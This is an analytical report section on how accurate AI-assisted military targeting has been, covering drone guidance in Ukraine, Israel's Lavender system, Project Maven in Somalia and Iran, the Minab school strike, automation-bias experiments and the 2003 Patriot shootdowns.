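### When guidance helps

The clearest evidence that guidance helps comes from flights that would have failed without it. In Hunder's article, a Ukrainian pilot recalls a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Ukraine has put such systems into thousands of drones. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged that by mid-2026 Russian jamming had failed to keep pace with Ukraine's drones. The newsletter Trench Art argues that Jajcay was right at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem, in FPV drones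 in 2025 and in longer-range ones in 2026. Neither source gives a hit rate.

Pilots who still have a good video link are less impressed by terminal guidance. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, quotes a drone regiment officer who said that "pixel lock", a common form of terminal guidance, "leads to a massive reduction in effectiveness" except against certain kinds of target. Ukrainian operators generally found pixel lock useful against air defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines.

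These views are compatible if guidance is worse than a pilot with a link but better than no pilot. In Jajcay's figures, drones that kept their link succeeded 68 per cent of the time. If guidance did half as well, at 34 per cent, a team that used it on every flight would see its success rate drop from 43 to 34 per cent, while using it only when the link failed would raise the rate to about 56 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because some drones lose the link before the pilot finds a target to lock on to.

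Camouflage is a separate problem, because the software or the pilot has to find the target first. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. In March 2026 he told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because they are camouflaged. He thinks it suits massive offensives, where targets are in the open. An operator orders the final strike by Aero Center's front-line drones and by those of the other Ukrainian companies the reporter spoke to.

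Matviyuk gave no count either, but had a commercial reason to quote a higher figure. The estimate is also consistent with a high hit rate after lock-on. If software found 45 per cent of the targets and 75 per cent of the drones that locked on then hit, drones that relied on the software to find targets would hit 34 per cent of them. CSIS lists resistance to decoys and camouflage among the software's strengths, but its section on current problems describes inflatable tanks and camouflage that confuse both algorithms and operators.

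### Helsing's HX-2 at the front

Helsing's HX-2 hit its target in all 17 launches in the German trial near Munster, but its early record in Ukraine was much worse. The German newspaper Die Welt reported that a Ukrainian document submitted to Germany's defence ministry recorded five hits in 14 cases, or 36 per cent. *WELT*, Militarnyi's summary of that story, also cites a Bloomberg investigation of front-line tests by a Ukrainian drone centre, in which only 25 per cent of HX-2s could launch. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult.

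The published accounts do not make clear whether the 14 cases include failed launches. If they do, the two figures must come from different tests, because a drone that launches a quarter of the time cannot hit its target in 36 per cent of attempts. If both figures describe the same tests, the 14 cases exclude failed launches, and the hit rate per attempted launch would be about 9 per cent.

With only 14 cases, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 13 to 65 per cent. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the test range and the front. A drone that hit 84 per cent of the time, the lower limit from the Munster trial, would do this badly in about one in 16,000 series of 14.

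Sources disagree on the cause. Militarnyi's summary attributes the problems to unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls, and describes them as mostly unrelated to Russian air defences. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the same 36 per cent to Russian jamming, which would be the more serious cause because the drone is marketed as resistant to jamming. It is also unclear how many of the drones had the advertised software. According to a German military presentation reported in The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*, some lacked their AI terminal guidance and target-finding software, so the 36 per cent may be a poor measure of how well the guidance works.

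Helsing disputed most of this. According to Kyiv Post, the company said it did not know of the presentation and denied that many drones failed on take-off, and a spokeswoman for the German defence ministry said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the document. In a statement of 19 January, Helsing (2026) said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2, and that the unit which tested it wanted over 1,000 more. It also cited hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya, where nobody was trying to stop the drones. The company called the documented hit rate of the first flights at the front "encouraging" and said it was too early to draw conclusions (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, 2026). Helsing did not reply when the German broadcaster DW asked for the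 current rate in April.

DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) is a reporter's eyewitness account of an HX-2 crew at work near Pokrovsk. On the first attempt, the motor did not start. On the second, the drone took off, but the crew aborted the flight because clouds made navigation difficult. On its next deployment, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The crew therefore scored a hit in one of three launch attempts, one of two flights, and its only attack.

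The unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, told DW that Helsing's older drone, the HF-1, had also started badly but improved after feedback, and had since hit more than 50 per cent of its targets in the area. A hit rate per target can be much higher than a hit rate per drone. For example, if each drone hit 30 per cent of the time and the crew sent two at every target, they would hit 51 per cent of the targets.

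*Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry source who said that by October 2026 Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year. Users praised the drone for reaching targets near Donetsk, where jamming blocks drones that depend on Starlink's satellites. In July, Helsing had told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to judge their performance. Both statements could be true if most of the missions came later, but thousands of flights would now be enough to calculate a precise hit rate. The only rate Helsing gave was again from a trial, "100%" over three weeks in Portugal. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express cautioned that the front-line claims were hard to check independently, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход*.

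### Anduril's Altius

The American company Anduril sent about 100 of its Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023, DroneXL (2025) reports. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the drones lost connection and missed their targets. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people, including former Anduril staff and people working with drones in Ukraine, and found a gap between the company's claims of battlefield readiness and the performance of some of its drones.

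According to the Ukrainian site dev.ua, Anduril answered that such problems are typical of weapons development and that its drones had hit a significant number of Russian targets. Britain ordered more Altius drones for Ukraine's navy in March 2025, and its defence ministry said the navy was satisfied with them. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing state secrets. The navy and the security service may have used the drones differently, over sea and over land. Neither Anduril nor its critics published the number of flights or hits, so outsiders cannot calculate a hit rate.

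### What videos and logs can prove

A video can prove that a drone struck something at least once, but not how often drones fail, because units and companies have little reason to publish misses. Jajcay found that the impressive strikes people see on social media were rare. Results are even harder to count for guided drones, which are most useful when the pilot has lost the video feed. The outcome may then be unknown unless another drone is watching. DW's crew had a recording of the truck from a second drone.

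Footage also exaggerates damage. Watling reports that Ukrainian analysts estimated drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggested, because the Russians later recovered and repaired many of the damaged guns. Gunship crews over Laos had made a similar mistake with trucks.

A log of every drone prepared, launched and lost, like Jajcay's, is enough to calculate one unit's success rate. It isn't enough to calculate how much of that rate is due to guidance unless the guided and unguided drones attacked similar targets in similar conditions. Because pilots choose when to lock on, guidance will look worse than it is if they use it mainly under jamming, and better if they use it mainly against easy targets in the open.

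Nearly everyone who supplies figures also has an interest in them. Companies and their rivals compete for contracts, and front-line units depend on manufacturers for repairs and improvements. Outsiders cannot check most of the records because they are secret. In these accounts, only Jajcay's definition of a hit explicitly required the drone to have struck the right target, and the evidence for that came from the team itself.

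## Systems that recommend targets: Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Drone crews can often see on video whether they hit the vehicle they aimed at, but video is much less help in checking whether a person or building proposed by software was a fighter or a military site. Armies that use target-recommendation systems have published almost nothing about how often the proposals are wrong. Most of the evidence on Gaza comes from Israeli intelligence officers who talked to reporters. In Somalia a monitoring group counted civilian deaths, and in Iran investigators tried to find out why American missiles had hit a school.

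### Gaza: the officers' account of Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli army system that rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, an article in the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war that began in October 2023. According to the officers, the army gave the software data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The software learned which features these members shared, then scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit lists features such a machine could use, including changing phones every few months. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

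According to The Conversation, the army used Lavender alongside Habsora, which proposes buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts the army when someone on Lavender's list goes home, often to their family.

The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, based on a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed units to act on Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

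The check was in some ways a good estimate of alert precision, because the sample was random and several hundred cases leave a margin of error of only three or four percentage points. On a list of 37,000, an error rate of 10 per cent means about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The same result sounds much better as a false alarm rate. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so Lavender wrongly marked only about one in 600 of those who were not militants, or 0.16 per cent.

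The ground truth was much weaker because nobody could visit the people in the sample, so staff presumably judged them from the same kinds of records that Lavender used. The officers said Lavender had wrongly flagged people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or who used a phone that a militant had once owned. Staff reading the same phone records could easily have made the same mistake, and the check would then have counted it as a success. The check could also have overstated Lavender's errors if staff recorded one whenever they could not confirm that a person belonged to Hamas.

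The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. Its employees therefore included police officers, rescue workers and officials. Under the law of war, an army may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Israel has long argued that many of Gaza's police also belong to the armed wing, so people disagree even about which jobs are civilian. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data.

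Suppose the staff checked 400 people and found that 360 had some tie to Hamas, but 60 of those 360 were police or rescue workers who did no fighting. Precision would be 90 per cent if any tie counts and 75 per cent if only fighters count. The officers did not give the real split between fighters and non-fighters.

One officer told Abraham that the length of the list also kept changing, depending on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence staff. Lowering a cut-off adds the people against whom the evidence is weakest. These additions tend to be wrong more often than the rest, so an error rate measured on one version of the list is a poor guide to a longer version. For example, if 95 per cent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people on a list are militants and 84 per cent of the next 17,000 are, the whole list is still 90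 per cent correct.

The 10 per cent figure does not cover the ways a strike could go wrong after a suspect was correctly identified. The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and that they sometimes bombed a house when the suspect was not in it. They also said the army had been willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

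The army denied much of the account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either version, because the army has not released the sample. The Guardian's report isn't a second source, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The officers were describing their own work, which supports their account, and someone trying to discredit the system would be unlikely to invent a 90 per cent success rate.

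### Israel's records of the dead, and face recognition

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that named 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. Named fighters were therefore 17 per cent of the dead, and the reporters concluded that the other 83 per cent were civilians. Israeli officials had publicly claimed that as many as 20,000 militants were dead, which would be 38 per cent of the total.

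The 83 per cent is probably somewhat too high as a share of recorded deaths, because the database leaves out fighters whom analysts could not name. But the ministry's total also leaves out bodies still under the rubble. The army did not dispute the database when +972 and Local Call first asked about it. It later told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect, without specifying which ones.

Even an exact figure for the civilian share of the dead would not show how often Lavender was wrong. If the software chose every target correctly and each strike killed the target and five civilians in the house, 83 per cent of the dead would be civilians. The share would be the same if five names in every six were wrong and each strike killed only the person it was aimed at. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Abraham blamed the deaths of whole families on the targeting systems combined with an "extremely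 permissive" bombing policy.

There is less evidence about face recognition in Gaza. In April 2025 The New York Times reported that soldiers had arrested and interrogated Palestinians whom the software had wrongly identified as wanted militants. Intelligence officers told the newspaper that the software had trouble with partly hidden faces. A year earlier the newspaper had identified the supplier as Corsight, whose software the National Physical Laboratory later tested on sunny days in London.

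At the false alarm rate measured in the test, the software would wrongly flag about 170 people for every million who passed a checkpoint. A watchlist of 37,000, about twice as long as the test's, would roughly double that number. The officers gave no count of mistaken arrests, so nobody can tell how much worse the software did in Gaza. Each mistake there certainly did more harm, since a false alert in London usually ends with an identity check.

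### Somalia before and after Maven

Monitors can count deaths from air strikes without knowing how an army chose its targets. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. According to Manson's history of Project Maven, US forces at Somalia's Baledogle airbase began using the project's recognition software in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises the investigation's findings.

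| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike.

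The increase in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

Until March 2017, commanders needed near certainty before a strike that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. That month, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules applied. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and private contractors did more of the work.

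Looser rules would lead to more strikes, including more on doubtful targets, whatever software the analysts used. Software that finds possible targets faster would also lead to more strikes. Both arrived within a year, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The looser rules were also already in force for about the last nine months of the "before" period. The Intercept's version of the article acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise.

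If researchers knew which strikes had used Maven, they could compare them with others that commanders ordered under the same rules in the same months. Shabibi reports that the number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is classified. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when Airwars and The Independent asked whether particular air strikes had relied on AI, a US military spokesperson replied that there was "no way of knowing". If the military really has no record of which strikes used AI, it cannot measure AI's effect on civilian deaths either.

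The result also depends on which years are compared. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives Airwars' totals for longer periods. Under Presidents Bush and Obama, there were 67 confirmed or alleged actions and at least 59 alleged civilian deaths, or 0.88 per action. In Trump's first term, there were 276 actions and at least 134 alleged civilian deaths, or 0.49 per action. By this measure, the average action became less deadly for civilians while Maven was in use. This is also weak evidence about the software, because the earlier total rests on few actions spread over many years, and the totals include ground raids.

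Airwars and the US military also disagree about how many civilians have died in Somalia. In early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations there, a woman and a child killed in 2018. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that the command had tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. Airwars' running tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from reports that the group rates as fair or that the US has confirmed, while US forces admit five.

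Airwars relies largely on local reports, some of which may be wrong or come from people who support the militants. A constant bias would not affect a before-and-after comparison, but reporting may have improved as strikes became more frequent and drew more attention, which would make the second period look worse.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. It may have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused, but nobody has published figures that could show this. Maven's early models scored poorly in unfamiliar terrain, but those scores are also little help in judging the software's effect in Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

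A strike in Syria illustrates how successful detection can still lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Shabibi recounts that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the three men in the vehicle. The third, Barakat, lost an arm and later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review.

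### The school at Minab

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026. Within about two hours, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. AP (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Footage showed a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have. The provincial governor put the strike at 10.45, an hour after the campaign began, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), while a teacher who survived remembered about 11.16. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children.

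| Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | more than 150 |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Early press and legal commentary | over 170, or at least 175 |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Airwars, 8 October | at least 157, including 123 children |

Early counts of the dead were uncertain. An Iranian parliamentary spokesperson said rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, and many families learned their relatives' fate only from DNA tests. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported that the agency could not reach the site to verify the toll because Iran requires foreign media to get explicit approval. Egypt Independent's figure of 168 children, taken from state media, is probably the total dead, not children alone, since the prosecutor gave 168 as the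 earlier total. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a figure of over 170, and the legal site Lawfare gives at least 175.

The later counts nearly agree. The prosecutor's 156 include 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician, an unborn child and a boy whose remains nobody has found. Airwars (2026) requires independent sources for each name on a government's list, and at first it could match only 152. It now counts 157, all identified by name. This is a much firmer death toll than anyone has for Gaza or Somalia, but it does not explain how a school came to be on a target list.

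### A database entry nobody corrected

The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military, and had once been part of the same compound. Press reports, mostly based on unnamed officials, give the following sequence:

- About ten years before the strike, a wall separated the school from the base.
- By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.
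- In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets.
- Over the following years, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.
- In 2026 officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, took the strike coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as part of the base.

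The main target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing, none of the databases held the right location, whereas for Minab the right information existed but the people choosing targets could not see it.

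The New York Times reported that planners used seven-year-old satellite images, which would date them to about 2019. The commercial images showed the pitch by 2018, so the planners' images may have shown it too, if they were detailed enough. Newer images would have helped only if somebody had compared them with the database entry. Specialists can compare old and new images for changes, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a review. Without one, a human reviewer would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

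Target vetting would have been another chance to catch the mistake, but US doctrine makes it optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not clear whether the review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 it was hard to find people to do the work. The Pentagon had more recently cut its civilian-protection staff.

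### People or software

The first accounts attributed the school bombing to human mistakes. In March The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated data. According to Futurism's summary of that story, the military was still examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, but officials told the Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error" either way. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that the strike did not necessarily use the part of Maven that runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model.

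The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which uses AI, supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, which cites Reuters. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign.

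In September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI, a finding missing from early accounts. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which relayed the American reporting on 20 September. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. MyJoyOnline reports that the head of Palantir's British business had earlier said that militaries decide how to use Maven.

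The March and September accounts are compatible. The database was wrong long before CENTCOM used Maven, and planners working without AI could have bombed the school from the same entry. No published account describes recognition software mistaking a picture of the school for a military building. But staff who thought the software was checking the data had less reason to check it themselves, so they may have lost one of the last chances to notice the mistake. Nobody has publicly explained why they expected Maven to check the data, or said whether they had been taught that it would not.

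Palantir's reply reasonably describes who maintains the database. It also means that any accuracy figure for Maven that assumes the underlying data is correct would leave out the error that led to this strike. Users can easily miss the distinction between Maven's errors and errors in its data, because old records look much like new ones on the same screen.

Speed may have added to the problem. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told the BBC, in a story carried by MyJoyOnline, that prioritizing speed and scale leaves very little time to verify targets. But CENTCOM had reviewed its targets before the war began, and the school had been wrongly listed for about a decade. Time pressure on the day of the strike cannot explain those earlier failures, though it could explain why nobody caught the error then.

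A single accident is not enough to calculate an error rate. One wrong target among 13,500 strikes would mean a success rate above 99.99 per cent, but that figure, like Hamre's 99.9 per cent for Yugoslavia, would be based only on known errors.

### What the Pentagon has not released

The finding of over-reliance on Maven comes from officials' descriptions of an unpublished report. Egypt Independent reports that investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, called the investigation complex and promised to publish the findings. In July the Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN story that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes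 the pressure from Congress that month.

In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a summary by an outlet hostile to the Trump administration, says the report had been almost finished for months. Until it is public, outsiders cannot tell how many staff relied on Maven in this way, whether the investigators tested what the software would have flagged, or how much weight they gave to AI compared with the database.

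In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported that it had "reasonable grounds" to consider the Minab strike an American war crime. It judged that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that leaving the database out of date was worse than negligent. The State Department dismissed the findings.

CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts had suggested a similar check to the Los Angeles Times, in which software would compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This could well have worked at Minab, because public sources showed a school on the site. It would not help with a house or workshop that no public map describes, and staff who expect the software to catch outdated entries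 may again stop looking for them.

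## Experiments and accidents with people checking the machine

Having a person approve each strike makes a targeting system more accurate only if that person rejects the right proposals. People often expect reviewers to catch the software's errors, but the investigators' reported finding that staff relied too much on software before the Minab strike is a reason to doubt that they will. In the example of the army trucks, the software flagged 16 targets and eight vehicles that were not targets. The table shows what three reviewers would do with those alerts.

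| Reviewer | Targets approved | Non-targets approved | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Rejects half at random | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Has a second source, and rejects six wrong alerts and two right ones | 14 | 2 | 88% |

The random reviewer spares four civilian vehicles but also eight army trucks, and each strike that goes ahead is as likely to be wrong as before. To raise alert precision, a reviewer has to reject a larger share of the wrong alerts than of the right ones.

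### Advice that was right half the time

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit, then had seven or ten seconds for each of ten harder ones, in which some features were hidden. After most answers, they received advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

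Participants averaged 2.65 out of five in practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The advice they received was no more accurate than a coin toss, but nobody told them so. They changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving it. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements.

Soldiers might be better than civilians at rejecting wrong AI advice. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

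Those percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds when it was wrong, the figures were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. These still include rounds in which the AI repeated the person's own mistake. If first answers were as accurate as during practice (77 per cent for cadets, 52 per cent for civilians), cadets gave up a correct answer after wrong advice about 11 per cent of the time, and civilians about 35 per cent.

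Cadets were clearly harder to mislead than civilians, but the reason is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues credit military and AI training but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible, since the cadets were volunteers, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The 45 per cent figure seems inflated. For the cadets, it covers 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 easy rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9) in which they should have received AI advice. It therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet kept it.

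For anyone buying a targeting system, the experiment's most useful result is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when told its testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, which it would be if the description reflected a real difference in reliability. But both kinds of adviser were right equally often in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to an unsupported claim.

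A fielded system should be right much more often than a coin flip, so deferring to it would be a mistake less often. But people may also check it less. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

Random advice from a robot also lowered participants' accuracy by about 20 per cent in the two simulations described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants identified figures as enemies or civilian allies before the robot gave its feedback. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so bad advice was more likely to stop a justified attack than to cause a wrongful one.

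### False alarms and tired operators

Navies already use software that draws boxes around possible mines in sonar pictures of the seabed. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested 70 university students with such an aid. Half the pictures contained a mine. The aid had two settings, both right 83 per cent of the time. One gave false alarms on 12 per cent of the empty pictures. The other gave false alarms on 24 per cent but missed fewer mines.

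| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No aid, first block | 70% |
| Aid with few false alarms | 81% |
| Aid with many false alarms | 82% |
| No aid, later block | 84% |

The last row suggests that most of the 11-point gain between the first two rows came from practice, though a vendor could advertise all of it. Students were also significantly worse at telling mines from other objects with the high-false-alarm aid than without any aid in the later block. Telling them the false alarm rate raised their trust in the aid and made their own judgements steadier, but did not make them better at finding mines.

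Mines are much rarer at sea. If one picture in 100 contained a mine, fewer than four in 100 alerts from the high-false-alarm setting would be correct. Operators who get that many false alarms may start to ignore correct alerts, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with a simulated drone in which people followed alerts less often when many were false. It cites another in which people trusted an aid less when it made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on hard ones.

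Smith and colleagues' own experiment used 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in sonar searches. They stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched simulated seabeds four times, once without the aid and three times with it. Their detection held steady as they tired, but their trust in the aid fell and their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Commanders use those confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate a contact. The aid may have offset the effects of fatigue on detection, but the study cannot show this because the only session without it was held while the operators were still alert.

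### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot system mistook a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed the missile coming straight at them. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that the software's criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world and were broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. The crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft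 answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds, but the inquiry had the witness statements and examined the event in much more detail. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early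 and trust the system.

US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement when they fired, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then added a human check, which failed the following month. According to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, batteries left the software in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the missile.

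The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. If the same interference distorted the tracks at all three sites, their agreement was little better evidence than one site's judgment.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the identification signals had performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises, and that batteries received too little information from other radars. It also criticised the largely automatic operating method, in which operators were trained to trust the software. That method suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had misclassified one flight in 1,000, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

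As with the police cameras in London, the error rate depends on what the mistakes are divided by. The two shootings were 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements, but they amounted to only one per 20,500 friendly flights.

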